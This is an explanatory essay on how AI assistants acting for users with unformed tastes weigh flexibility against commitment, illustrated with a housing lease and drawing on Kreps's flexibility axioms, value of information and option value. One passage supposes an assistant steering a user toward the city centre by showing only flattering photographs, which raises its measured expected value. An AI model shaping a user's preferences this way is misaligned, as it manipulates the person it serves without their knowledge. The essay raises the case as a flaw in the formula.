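# How AI assistants should weigh flexibility against commitment for users still discovering their preferences

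## An assistant acting for someone who does not yet know what they want

An AI assistant here means a program that answers a person's questions and also acts for them by searching, comparing, booking and buying. The person often does not yet have clear preferences, although designers usually assume that they do and that the assistant only has to learn and satisfy them. People who move to an unfamiliar city or take up a new sport find out what they like partly by living with what they chose, and an assistant may have to act before then. It can commit to its best guess of what the person will want, or it can keep several options open until the person knows more, though this has drawbacks. Economists have studied this trade-off since at least the 1970s. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) showed that people who like to keep extra options may be choosing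 as if unsure of their own future tastes.

The problem is now a practical one. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, reached subscribers on the $20-a-month plan in December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among the everyday jobs, watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences, but this instruction is clear only if the user has those preferences. US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), but approval protects people only from choices they can already recognise as wrong.

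### The housing example

A user is moving to a city they have never lived in and asks an assistant to find housing. The assistant can sign a year's lease in the centre, sign one in a suburb, or rent by the month at extra cost and leave the lease for later. There is a 0.6 chance that the user will turn out to prefer the centre and a 0.4 chance that they will prefer the suburb. A home that matches their taste is worth 10 to them, and one that does not is worth 4.

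The 10 and the 4 are utilities, numbers that express how good an outcome is for the user. The unit is arbitrary, but differences count: a gain of 6 is worth three times a gain of 2. A taste state is one of the ways the user's preferences may turn out, unknown at the time the assistant acts; this example has two. The expected value of a move is the average of its utilities across the taste states, with each utility weighted by the probability of its state:

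- lease in the centre: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6
- lease in the suburb: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

An assistant that has to sign today should therefore sign in the centre. If it knew the user's taste, it could secure 10 every time, which is 2.4 more than it can expect from the centre. So finding out the user's taste is worth at most 2.4, minus any extra rent, delay or annoyance this causes.

A menu is a set of options from which someone will choose later. A user who rents by the month has a menu of two, the centre and the suburb, while a user who signs a binding lease in the centre has a menu of one. Flexibility means keeping options on the menu, and commitment means removing them or making them harder to take.

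How strongly a choice commits the user depends on its exit cost, the amount they must pay to undo it, which can range from nothing to a prohibitive sum. Suppose the lease in the centre allows the user to leave early for a fee worth 2, and they discover soon after moving in whether the centre suits them. If it does not, they pay the fee, move to the suburb and end with 8 instead of 4. The lease is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. With a fee of 6, the user would gain nothing by leaving, so the lease would be as binding as one with no exit.

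Flexibility is valuable in this example only because the user may learn something before making the later choice. Without that learning, the longer menu would cost more than a lease in the centre and have no advantage over it.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A probability of 0.6 fits three quite different situations, and the arithmetic so far does not separate them.

The user may know that they prefer the centre but not have said so. Much of the formal work on AI assistance starts from this case. An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that the assistant must infer from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a version in which a random draw at the start fixes the reward parameters, the numbers that determine what counts as success. The person's behaviour can depend on those parameters, but the assistant's cannot because it cannot observe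 them.

Or the user may have a taste they have not yet discovered. Someone who grew up in a village may be unable to tell whether they would enjoy living above a row of bars, though a few weeks there would show them. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from writing. A user wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but cannot answer when the assistant asks what kind. One draft strikes them as too intimate and the next as too distant. Several turns later, they realise that they wanted something emotionally restrained but still revealing. In the paper's model, the user can express only the wishes they have already discovered, and they discover others when the assistant's reply happens to touch on them.

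The remaining possibility is that the user's taste is unformed. They could become equally content in the city or the suburbs, depending on where they end up living, whom they meet and perhaps how the assistant described the two areas. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users start with no direction and construct their wishes during the conversation, and they note that this gives the assistant more influence over what those wishes become. Their own model excludes such users because it lets an assistant bring out only wishes the user already leans toward. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) also uses the word "construct" for its model of shoppers, which can mislead because every simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and that item fixes what they prefer on every feature. The shopper only becomes more aware of an existing taste, so this is a model of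 undiscovered taste. Psychologists and economists have long disputed how far real preferences are discovered and how far they are constructed.

When the user's taste is still unformed, the assistant's own conduct can change the 0.6, which no longer estimates an existing preference. Suppose that by sending only photographs of sunny flats above good cafés, the assistant raises to 0.9 the chance that the user ends up preferring the centre. The expected value of a lease there rises from 7.6 to 9.4. A program that maximised expected value as defined above would count this as an improvement, even though the assistant has learned nothing and the user has gained no options. The formula does not account for whether the user would object to being steered.

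### What a question is worth

The natural remedy for not knowing what someone wants is to ask them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the decision an exact form, which they describe as a choice between clarifying and committing. Let *b* be the assistant's belief, a probability for each taste state, and let *V(b)* be the expected value of the best move under that belief. A question *q* may draw various answers *y*, each of which would change the belief to some *b<sub>y</sub>*. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, less the value of acting now:

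VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) · *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*)

The assistant asks if this exceeds the cost of troubling the user, and otherwise commits.

The user with an unstated taste will answer "centre" with probability 0.6 and "suburb" with probability 0.4. Either answer lets the assistant secure 10, so the question is worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4, the whole gap. The assistant should ask unless asking is very burdensome.

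If the assistant asks the same question of a user who has not yet discovered their taste, the user will probably answer, since people tend to answer questions, but the answer will have no connection with the taste state. The assistant's belief should stay at 0.6, and its best move is still worth 7.6. The question therefore adds no value and takes up the user's time.

Many real users fall between these two. Say the user has a hunch that is right with probability *r*, whichever taste state is the true one. Following the hunch is worth 4 + 6*r*, and signing in the centre regardless is worth 7.6, so the assistant should follow the hunch only when *r* is above 0.6. If the hunch is no better than a coin flip (*r* = 0.5) and the assistant follows it as if it were knowledge, the result is worth 7.0, which is worse than if the assistant had never asked.

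The method of Dong and colleagues can lead to this mistake in practice. To estimate how a user might reply, they have a language model predict the answer assuming the user has a particular taste, and they allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice replies. A user simulated this way will tend to know what they want. Their formula would still give the right value for an uncertain user if the answer probabilities reflected that uncertainty.

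Asking works even less well when the user has not yet decided what they like, because they have no preference to report. Answering "the centre, I suppose" may help create the preference the question was meant to measure, since the user has now said it aloud and the listings that follow will all be central.

There is some direct evidence that plain questions fail to draw out some preferences, even for something as familiar as a sweater. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying one and gave them ten questions, each about a different feature. Participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for a technical explanation. None of them answered all ten outright. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study was small, the purchase was imaginary, and any written preference counted as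 a success, so it cannot show whether people would have liked the sweater they described.

However, a question that contains a concrete example can help a person who has no answer to an open one, and Kim and colleagues' model allows for this. A user who shrugs at "What sort of area would you like?" may realize, when asked "Would you mind a bar downstairs?", that they would mind a great deal.

### The moves open to the assistant

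Software designers faced a simpler version of this decision in the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then used it to choose whether to do nothing, ask, or go ahead. Going ahead is better than doing nothing once the probability passes a threshold, which depends on how much harm an unwanted action does compared with a missed one. These three moves were enough because LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, whereas the housing assistant needs six.

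| Move | In the housing example | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Sign a year's lease in the centre | Secures 7.6 on present knowledge |
| Wait | Rent by the month | Keeps both areas on the menu, for extra rent |
| Ask | Put the choice to the user | Brings out an unstated taste |
| Show examples | Send listings and arrange viewings in both areas | Lets the user recognise a taste they could not describe |
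| Arrange a trial | Book a few weeks in each area | Gives the user experience of living there |
| Commit with an exit clause | Sign in the centre with a fee for leaving early | Takes the likelier option and limits the loss if it is wrong |

Committing at once is sometimes right even when the assistant is quite unsure of the user's taste. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should act whenever a single action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. A quiet flat on the edge of the centre might please this user either way, in which case the 0.6 no longer matters. The assistant should ask when each possible preference could be met but no single action would meet them all. When nothing on the market fits the request, it should suggest the smallest change to the request that the user's instructions permit. Li and colleagues found that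 language models could spot the cases that called for a question or a change, but still asked or suggested a change when an acceptable action was already available. The rule for acting also suits users who do not know their own taste, but where the other rule would have the assistant ask, these users need examples or a trial instead.

The right approach depends on what the user is missing. Saracay and colleagues borrow a classification from economics that sorts a product's features by what a buyer needs to judge them. People can state a preference about price or size if someone asks. They can judge other features only after seeing real options, and a few, such as the difference between two similar fabrics, only after an explanation. Housing adds features that no viewing will reveal, such as the noise at two in the morning or how the commute feels in the third week. To judge those, the user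 needs a trial, which means taking an option partly to learn how much they like it.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of help. A person chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and experiences how good each choice is. A robot sees only what the person asks for and can substitute another option, including one the person would never have tried alone. The robot is useful to someone who explores too little because it can make these substitutions, but this also means it sometimes overrides a request. A tenant might accept that for a weekend, but probably not for a year.

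Unlike a trial, waiting by itself teaches a user nothing. A user who spends three months in an airport hotel can still choose either area but knows no more about them. A user who rents monthly in the centre can also still choose either area, and learns what living in the centre is like.

A lease with an exit clause can give the user the same flexibility as monthly renting, often for less. The user pays the fee of 2 only if the centre turns out to be wrong, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, whereas the extra for monthly renting is due whatever they discover. If the user would learn equally well under both arrangements, the exit clause is better when that extra exceeds 0.8. This assumes that a tenant who has unpacked and is mildly unhappy will notice in time, pay the fee and leave. A tenant who would stay regardless gets 7.6 from the lease, with or without the clause.

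## Kreps's axioms for preferring more options

In the standard economic model of choice, a menu is worth exactly as much as its best item. Someone who knows they will order steak gains nothing if the restaurant also serves chicken. Let *x* ≿ *x*′ mean that a person finds menu *x* at least as good as menu *x*′, let *x* ~ *x*′ mean that they find the two equally good, and let *x* ∪ *x*′ be the menu that combines them. The standard model then has this consequence:

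if *x* ≿ *x*′, then *x* ~ *x* ∪ *x*′

Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) point out in *Temptation* that economists don't need to study the choice of menus separately if a person's ranking of the items already determines their ranking of the menus.

Kreps gave a simple example of someone who breaks the rule. A diner has to book a restaurant before knowing what they will feel like eating. There is a 0.9 chance they will want steak and a 0.1 chance they will want chicken. The meal they want is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The expected value is therefore 0.9 for a restaurant that serves only steak, 0.1 for one that serves only chicken, and 1 for one that serves both. The diner prefers the steak restaurant to the chicken restaurant but would still gain 0.1 if the steak restaurant added chicken to its menu.

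The housing menus work the same way. The centre alone is worth 7.6 and the suburb alone 6.4, but a menu with both is worth 10 to a user who learns their taste before choosing, ignoring any loss from delay. Adding the suburb to a menu with only the centre raises its value by 2.4, even though the suburb is the worse choice today.

Economists had wanted a theory of this for some time. Tjalling Koopmans explored the idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962) but later told a conference that his speculations had not gone far. There he described a planner who accepts a sacrifice now to "leave open more doors in the future", for instance by building factories that can make many kinds of goods, even though a specialised plant would be cheaper for any one of them. He thought the idea important in practice and hard to formalise.

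*Temptation Driven Preferences* notes that a menu in this theory can be an action that affects later opportunities, as well as a list of options. Koopmans's factories, a monthly rental, and an assistant's policy of asking before it signs anything therefore all count as menus.

### The two axioms and the theorem

The restaurant calculation starts from probabilities and arrives at a ranking of menus. Kreps worked in the opposite direction. He took the ranking as given and asked when an observer could explain it by uncertainty about future tastes. Suppose there are finitely many options, and the person can compare any two menus and does so consistently (if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*). Two further axioms are enough:

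- *Monotonicity*: if *x* contains *x*′, then *x* ≿ *x*′.
- *Redundancy*: if *x* ~ *x* ∪ *x*′, then *x* ∪ *x*″ ~ *x* ∪ *x*′ ∪ *x*″ for every menu *x*″.

Under monotonicity, a menu is at least as good as any of its subsets. Under redundancy, if adding *x*′ to *x* gains nothing, then adding *x*′ to a larger menu that contains *x* also gains nothing. For example, if a user sees no benefit in adding the airport district to a list with the centre on it, they should see no benefit in adding it to a list with both the centre and the suburb.

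Kreps's Theorem 1 states that a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when there is a finite set *S* of taste states and a function *U* such that the person ranks menus by

*v*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*s* ∈ *S*</sub> max<sub>*z* ∈ *x*</sub> *U*(*z*, *s*)

Here *U*(*z*, *s*) is the value of option *z* in taste state *s*. The person behaves as if they will learn their taste, choose the best item on the menu for it, and add up the values over all the tastes they might have. The formula has no separate probabilities because *U* already includes them. In the housing example, the centre contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the state where the user prefers the centre and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in the other, for the same total of 7.6.

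Anyone who follows the formula must satisfy the axioms. Adding options to a menu cannot lower the maximum in any state, so monotonicity holds. If adding *x*′ to *x* leaves the sum unchanged, then nothing in *x*′ beats the best option in *x* under any taste, so nothing in *x*′ can beat the best option in any larger menu that contains *x*.

The converse is harder to prove. The proof uses a relation called domination, where a menu *x* dominates *x*′ if *x* ~ *x* ∪ *x*′. By the redundancy axiom, a menu that dominates two others also dominates their union. Every menu *x* therefore has a largest menu that it dominates, called its closure, which consists of *x* and every option that would add nothing to it. The person finds *x* and its closure equally good.

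We can construct one taste state for each closure *m*, in which every option inside *m* carries a penalty *c*(*m*) and every option outside it carries none. A person can avoid the penalty by choosing an option outside *m*, so a menu incurs it only when all its options lie inside *m*. The value of a menu is then minus the sum of the penalties for all the closures that contain it.

We now choose penalties that reproduce the person's ranking, starting with the best menus and working down. Any closure strictly larger than the closure of *x* ranks strictly above it, since monotonicity rules out a lower rank and a tie would mean that *x* dominated the larger closure. So when we reach *x*, we have already fixed every penalty it incurs except the one for its own closure, and we can set that one to put *x* at the level we need. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) gives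 a simple proof of Kreps's result using a form of Möbius inversion, which recovers the terms of such sums from their totals.

In the housing example, neither area dominates the other, so each one-area menu is its own closure. The state attached to the centre is the one with a penalty on the centre, so the user prefers the suburb in that state. A penalty of 2.4 there puts the centre-only menu 2.4 below the menu with both areas, and a penalty of 3.6 in the other state puts the suburb-only menu 3.6 below it. Each penalty is the probability of a taste multiplied by what the user would lose by ending up in the wrong area (0.4 × 6 and 0.6 × 6).

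Kreps called his approach descriptive. The theorem lets an observer explain a ranking a person already has, but it cannot help someone who has yet to form one. A user who wanted advice on how much to give up for flexibility would have to list the ways their tastes might turn out, then judge how likely each is and how much would be at stake.

### Many sets of tastes fit the same ranking

The states in Kreps's theorem are the observer's modelling device, and quite different sets of them can fit the same person. With the coast added, the housing example has three areas, and a user might always prefer a longer list of areas but not mind which areas are on it. This user might have three possible tastes, in each of which one area is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. Summed over these tastes, menus of one, two and three areas are worth 1, 2 and 3. Or the user might have six possible tastes,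 one for each way of ordering the three areas, with the favourite worth 2, the runner-up 1 and the last 0. The menus are then worth 6, 10 and 12. Both accounts produce the same ranking of menus, but a second-best area is worth nothing to the user in the first and half as much as the favourite in the second.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini removed this ambiguity in 2001 by letting the options be lotteries. An application for a flat, for example, is a lottery between getting it and living somewhere else. Lotteries let an observer compare the sizes of gains as well as their order. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the user above gets one area or all three. With the first set of tastes, the flip is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as a guaranteed menu of two. With the second set, it is worth (6 + 12)/2 = 9, less than the 10 from a guaranteed menu of two.

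Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the corrected conditions. The ranking must be complete and consistent, must not jump when a menu changes slightly, and must put at least one menu strictly above another. It must also satisfy monotonicity and an axiom called independence: if the person prefers *x* to *y*, they prefer a mixture of *x* and *z* to the same mixture of *y* and *z*. The person then ranks menus by

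*V*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> μ(*s*) · max<sub>*z* ∈ *x*</sub> *U<sub>s</sub>*(*z*)

where μ(*s*) is a probability and *U<sub>s</sub>* gives the expected utility of each lottery under taste *s*. (If there are infinitely many tastes, an integral replaces the sum.) Kreps's redundancy axiom drops out of the list because it follows from the others. The set of possible tastes is now unique, as long as the observer does not count the same taste twice.

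Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks because, as Lipman and Pesendorfer explain, it combines the usual independence axiom for lotteries with indifference about when the uncertainty resolves. In a mixture of menus, the coin is flipped after the person has chosen, so they have to plan for both outcomes. A user who finds planning tiring would rather have the coin flipped before they choose.

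### Recovering the probabilities

Even when the tastes are unique, the model does not determine their probabilities. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, calls this the fundamental indeterminacy of the models of Kreps and of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini. Halving the probability of a taste and doubling all the utilities under it leaves the value of every menu unchanged. The two users below differ in how likely they are to prefer the centre and in how much that preference would matter to them, yet they value every housing menu identically.

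| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preferring the centre | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| If they prefer the centre: value of centre, suburb | 10, 4 | 12, 4.8 |
| If they prefer the suburb: value of centre, suburb | 4, 10 | 3.2, 8 |
| Menu: centre only | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Menu: suburb only | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Menu: both | 10 | 10 |

An assistant can treat the two users alike if it only has to rank these menus. It has to distinguish between them to forecast where they will live, or how much losing the suburb would matter to a user who turns out to prefer it (6 for A and 4.8 for B).

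Money offers one way to tell them apart. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, describe earlier work that identifies the probabilities by assuming that money is worth the same to a person in every taste state. With an exit fee of 2, the lease is again worth 9.2 to user A, but 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9.0 to user B. User A would therefore pay at most 1.6 for the exit clause, and user B at most 1.4. This method works only if the fee lowers the user's utility by the same amount whichever area they end up preferring.

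Sadowski's own method uses events that everyone can observe. In his example, a retailer signs a supply contract before she knows tomorrow's demand. Only she will learn the demand, but consumer confidence will be public, and the contract can offer her different quantities to choose from when confidence is high and when it is low. If high demand is more likely when confidence is high, the trades she will accept between the two cases reveal how likely she thinks high demand is at each level of confidence.

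Suppose the housing user's employer will soon announce whether staff must come to the office, with a known probability of one half for each answer. The user thinks they would prefer the centre with probability 0.8 if they must come in and 0.4 if they can work from home, which averages to the 0.6 used earlier. The assistant offers to raise the chance that an application for a central flat succeeds, but the rise would apply in only one of the two cases. The user values a rise of one percentage point in the office case as much as two points in the home case, because 0.8 is twice 0.4. The user's potential gain from a central flat is the same on both sides of this trade, so it cancels out. The corresponding trade for suburban flats gives a ratio of 0.2 to 0.6, or one third. Only one pair of probabilities fits both ratios. If *b* is the chance of preferring the centre when working from home, the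 first ratio makes the chance in the office case 2*b*. The second ratio then gives 1 − 2*b* = (1 − *b*)/3, so *b* = 0.4.

The method needs public events that shift the user's beliefs in enough different ways, at least one for each possible taste. It also assumes that the announcement changes how likely each taste is but not the stakes, and a daily commute would plausibly change both. Sadowski acknowledges this problem. One of his theorems shows that choices among contracts cannot reveal it, because his model fits people's choices equally well when their stakes shift. In those cases, the probabilities it gives are precise but wrong.

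Ahn and Sarver instead look at what people later choose from their menus. Their model requires that a person who values having an option sometimes takes it, and that a person who sometimes takes an option values having it. The second requirement makes an exception for ties, since someone who picks one of two identical flats at random loses nothing if the other disappears. If a person's choices meet both requirements, a single set of tastes explains both their choice of menu and their choice from it. The frequency of each choice gives the probabilities, and the ranking of menus then gives the stakes. If 60% of users like ours end up in the centre, they are like user A, and if 50% do, they are like user B.

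A person signs few leases, so an assistant would have to pool the choices of many users, which means assuming that they are alike, or rely on decisions that the same user makes often, such as where to eat. Krishna and Sadowski (2014), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, get around the lack of repeated choices instead by using how people trade consumption today against consumption later.

### An experiment with work contracts

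Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested this model on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Participants earned money by adding pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid a small amount for reaching a low target, a High contract paid more for reaching a high one, and a Flex contract included both targets. One Flex contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums and $0.40 for 50. Participants first worked under assigned contracts and then stated which contracts they would pay to have.

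In the baseline version, 35% of participants were willing to pay for Flex over both alternatives, and 48% were for at least some of the contract terms. Only 6% ever strictly preferred a smaller menu, so monotonicity mostly held. Participants who paid to add the high target to a Low contract, or the low target to a High contract, were more likely to use the target they had added. Excluding people who were indifferent, 96% of those who used the low target had strictly preferred Flex to High, and 83% of those who used the high target had strictly preferred Flex to Low. When Dean and McNeill randomized the number of sums in the high target and revealed it only after participants had picked a contract, demand for Flex rose, which suggests that uncertainty causes some of the demand.

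The percentages for flexibility exclude the 48% of participants who made plainly inferior choices elsewhere in the experiment, though including them raises the baseline figure to 43%. The tiny menus are a more serious limit. With only two targets, the redundancy axiom rules nothing out, and participants never have to work through a long list. The experiment supports monotonicity where an unwanted option is easy to ignore.

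### Where the axioms fail

An unforeseen taste can make a user's ranking misleading even when it satisfies both axioms. Suppose the user ranks the menus with and without the coast as equal, which both axioms allow, and drops the coast from the list. Six months later their sister moves there, and they would choose the coast if it were still available. In Ahn and Sarver's terms, the user satisfies the first of the two requirements that link menus to choices but fails the second, because they would choose an option they had not valued. Choices from the menu reveal the oversight, since people cannot show by their choice of menu that they care about something they have not thought of.

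A different user might expect surprises without being able to name them, and keep the coast as an option for that reason. Nehring says this kind of wish for flexibility reflects "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". Kreps's theorem still assigns this user a definite set of tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in a passage that Ahn and Sarver quote, take no position on whether people who fit the model foresee everything that matters to them.

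Very cautious people can break the redundancy axiom. Suppose a user looking for a home might turn out to prefer the centre, the suburb or the coast. A home in the preferred area is worth 10 and any other is worth 4, and the user scores each menu of areas by the taste under which it does worst. The centre alone scores 4. Adding the suburb still gives 4, because the user might turn out to prefer the coast. But if the coast is already on the menu, adding the suburb, which was redundant next to the centre alone, raises the score from 4 to 10. Dekel and colleagues print a related example by Jacob Sagi, in which a person multiplies the best values under two tastes, so improving one value adds nothing while the other is zero. An assistant that guards against the worst case on a user's behalf would rank menus in a way that Kreps's formula cannot represent.

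The effort of choosing can have the same effect. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, model people who are unsure of their tastes but can work them out, with effort, before choosing from the menu. Suppose this effort takes 3 off the value of the housing user's choice. With both areas on the menu, thinking leads to a home worth 10, or 7 after subtracting the effort. Choosing the centre without thinking is worth 7.6, so the user does that and the suburb adds nothing. Now add a flat on the main square, worth 12 to someone who prefers the centre and 0 to someone who prefers the suburb. With only the centre and the square, thinking is still not worthwhile, and the menu is worth 7.6. With all three options, thinking yields 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 8.2. The suburb now adds 0.6, which violates the redundancy axiom. Monotonicity still holds because this user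 can always ignore the extra options.

Monotonicity, the axiom that adding options never makes a menu worse, can fail when users cannot easily ignore the extra options. A user who feels obliged to read every listing may prefer a list of five flats to a list of forty that includes the same five. The assistant can influence whether the axiom holds in this case, because it can keep the other thirty-five flats available without showing them. Hiding an option does not help a user who knows it is there and would rather be unable to take it, such as someone who is trying to save but is drawn to expensive flats. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe models of temptation in which a combination of two menus is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. For the housing user, by contrast, the combination is better than either menu alone. An assistant that assumed monotonicity for everyone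 would keep adding options that some users would prefer not to have.

### What a wish for flexibility reveals

Suppose the housing user tells the assistant, "Don't rule out the suburb yet." If they satisfy Kreps's axioms, this means that the suburb is better than the centre under at least one taste they might turn out to have. It does not mean that they are leaning towards the suburb, and in the example they would still choose the centre if they had to decide today.

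The amount they would pay to keep the suburb open is more informative, but it still combines the probability of a loss with its size. A price of 2.4 could reflect a 0.4 chance of losing 6 or a 0.1 chance of losing 24. If the assistant negotiates an exit clause with a fee of 6, the clause is worthless to the first user but worth 0.1 × (24 − 6) = 1.8 to the second. The assistant should therefore ask how bad it would be to end up in the wrong area, as well as how likely that seems, before settling on a contract.

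The user may also want the option for a reason unrelated to their future tastes. Some people value having a choice that they never intend to use, and Ahn and Sarver suggest that a person who wants options but never takes them may have this preference for freedom of choice. Others may be putting off an unpleasant decision. Past behaviour can help to separate these cases, but only slowly. A traveller who has a 10% chance of cancelling each trip has a 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%, chance of cancelling none of seven. If a traveller always buys refundable tickets and has not cancelled any of their last seven trips, the assistant therefore still can't conclude that they don't need the flexibility. Evidence builds up even more slowly for decisions such as moving house, which most people do far less often than they travel.

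Silence about an option is even weaker evidence. A user who never mentions the coast may have rejected it or never thought of it. The assistant can easily find out by describing one flat there and seeing whether the user wants to keep it on the list.

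## Option value: what waiting is worth

Kreps's theorem explains a user's wish to keep the suburb open, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should delay a lease to do so. Environmental economists had studied that kind of decision a few years earlier. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked whether a planner should build on wild land before anyone knows its value in its natural state. Their answer depended on option value, the gain from waiting to learn more before making a choice that is hard to undo.

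In the housing example, let *q* be the chance that the user's taste becomes clear before they have to choose, *k* the cost of waiting (extra rent and a second move), and *f* the exit cost of a lease in the centre. A user who waits ends with 10 if their taste becomes clear, and otherwise takes the centre for an expected 7.6:

waiting = 7.6 + 2.4*q* − *k*

Suppose a user who signs today is equally likely to learn their taste. They then have a chance of 0.4*q* of discovering that they are in the wrong area. Leaving turns their 4 into 10 − *f*, which is worth doing if *f* is below 6:

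signing = 7.6 + 0.4*q*(6 − *f*)

The difference between the two is 0.4*qf* − *k*, so waiting is better when *k* is below 0.4*qf*. If *f* is 6 or more, the user would never pay to leave, and the limit stays at 0.4*q* × 6 = 2.4*q*.

### Uncertainty, irreversibility and information

The three factors in that product are the chance that the best guess is wrong, the chance of finding out in time, and the loss from undoing the choice. They correspond to the three conditions for option value in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for governments: uncertainty, an opportunity to learn, and irreversibility. Because the factors are multiplied, waiting gains the user nothing if any of them is zero, and the user still loses *k*.

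Uncertainty matters only if resolving it could change the choice. Suppose a user will either love the centre (a value of 20) or like it (10), while the suburb is worth 4 to them either way. They have a lot to learn about their preferences, but they would choose the centre whatever they learned. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) makes this point about software agents that can stop to diagnose how badly events have disrupted a plan. A diagnosis is valuable only if the agent believes the disruption could fall on either side of the point where its decision would change, and greater uncertainty does not guarantee that.

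If the user can undo the choice for free, signing today is worth as much as waiting and avoids any loss from delay. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) likewise states that waiting has no value to a firm that can always recover the full cost of its investment.

People most easily overlook the condition that new information must arrive. Without it, as the housing example showed at the start, flexibility is not worth giving anything up for. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. So "the user isn't sure" is an incomplete argument for delay. The assistant also has to identify what the user will find out, and by when.

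### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the 1974 model in Hanemann's notation. A planner owns a tract of wild land and can develop it now or later. Development is permanent. The planner knows the first-period benefits, *B*<sub>1</sub>, but the second-period benefits, *B*<sub>2</sub>, depend on an unknown θ, such as the medical value of a plant that grows there. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best plan is always to develop all of the land or none of it. In the formulas below, 1 stands for developed land, 0 for wild land, and E for the expected value.

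Developing now leaves no later choice:

*V*<sub>now</sub> = *B*<sub>1</sub>(1) + E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)]

A planner who holds off and expects no news will have to choose in the second period on averages:

*V*<sub>blind</sub> = *B*<sub>1</sub>(0) + max{E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(0, θ)], E[*B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)]}

A planner who holds off and expects to learn θ will be able to fit the choice to the facts:

*V*<sub>learn</sub> = *B*<sub>1</sub>(0) + E[max{*B*<sub>2</sub>(0, θ), *B*<sub>2</sub>(1, θ)}]

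The last two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. For every θ, the best choice for that θ is at least as good as one fixed beforehand, so *V*<sub>learn</sub> is never below *V*<sub>blind</sub>. The difference between them is the option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, which economists now usually call quasi-option value.

When the model is applied to housing, signing a binding lease in the centre corresponds to developing the land, and ending up in the suburb corresponds to leaving it wild. Then *V*<sub>now</sub> is 7.6 and *V*<sub>blind</sub> is 7.6 − *k*. If the user's taste becomes clear with probability *q*, *V*<sub>learn</sub> is 7.6 + 2.4*q* − *k*, and the quasi-option value is 2.4*q*.

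Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the model with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which might allow breeders to produce a perennial crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion if the land is developed and $0.763 billion if it is preserved. The option value was still $0.328 billion, because preservation might turn out to be far better than expected. A planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

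In an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe the quantity as a shadow tax that corrects a planner who works only with averages. A booking program that ignores what its user might learn compares 7.6 for signing with 7.6 − *k* for waiting, and always signs. If it deducts 2.4*q* from the value of signing, it makes the right choice at every *k*. The tax lowers the value of committing, but committing may still be best, and Arrow and Fisher never held that irreversible acts are wrong in themselves.

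### Two quantities called option value

Investment economists arrived at a different measure. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated an opportunity to invest as a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later without obliging them to. Their measure, known as real option value, is how much better it is to choose between investing now and later than to choose between investing now and never. Fisher argued in 2000 that it was equivalent to quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that it was not.

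Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the exact relation, which also appears in his article *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). It requires one more value, *V*<sub>never</sub>, for a person who passes up the commitment now and cannot make it later. For the housing user, this means renting for a while and then taking the suburb, which is worth 6.4 − *k*. The definitions are:

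- quasi-option value = *V*<sub>learn</sub> − *V*<sub>blind</sub>
- simple option value = *V*<sub>blind</sub> − *V*<sub>never</sub>
- net present value of committing = *V*<sub>now</sub> − *V*<sub>never</sub>
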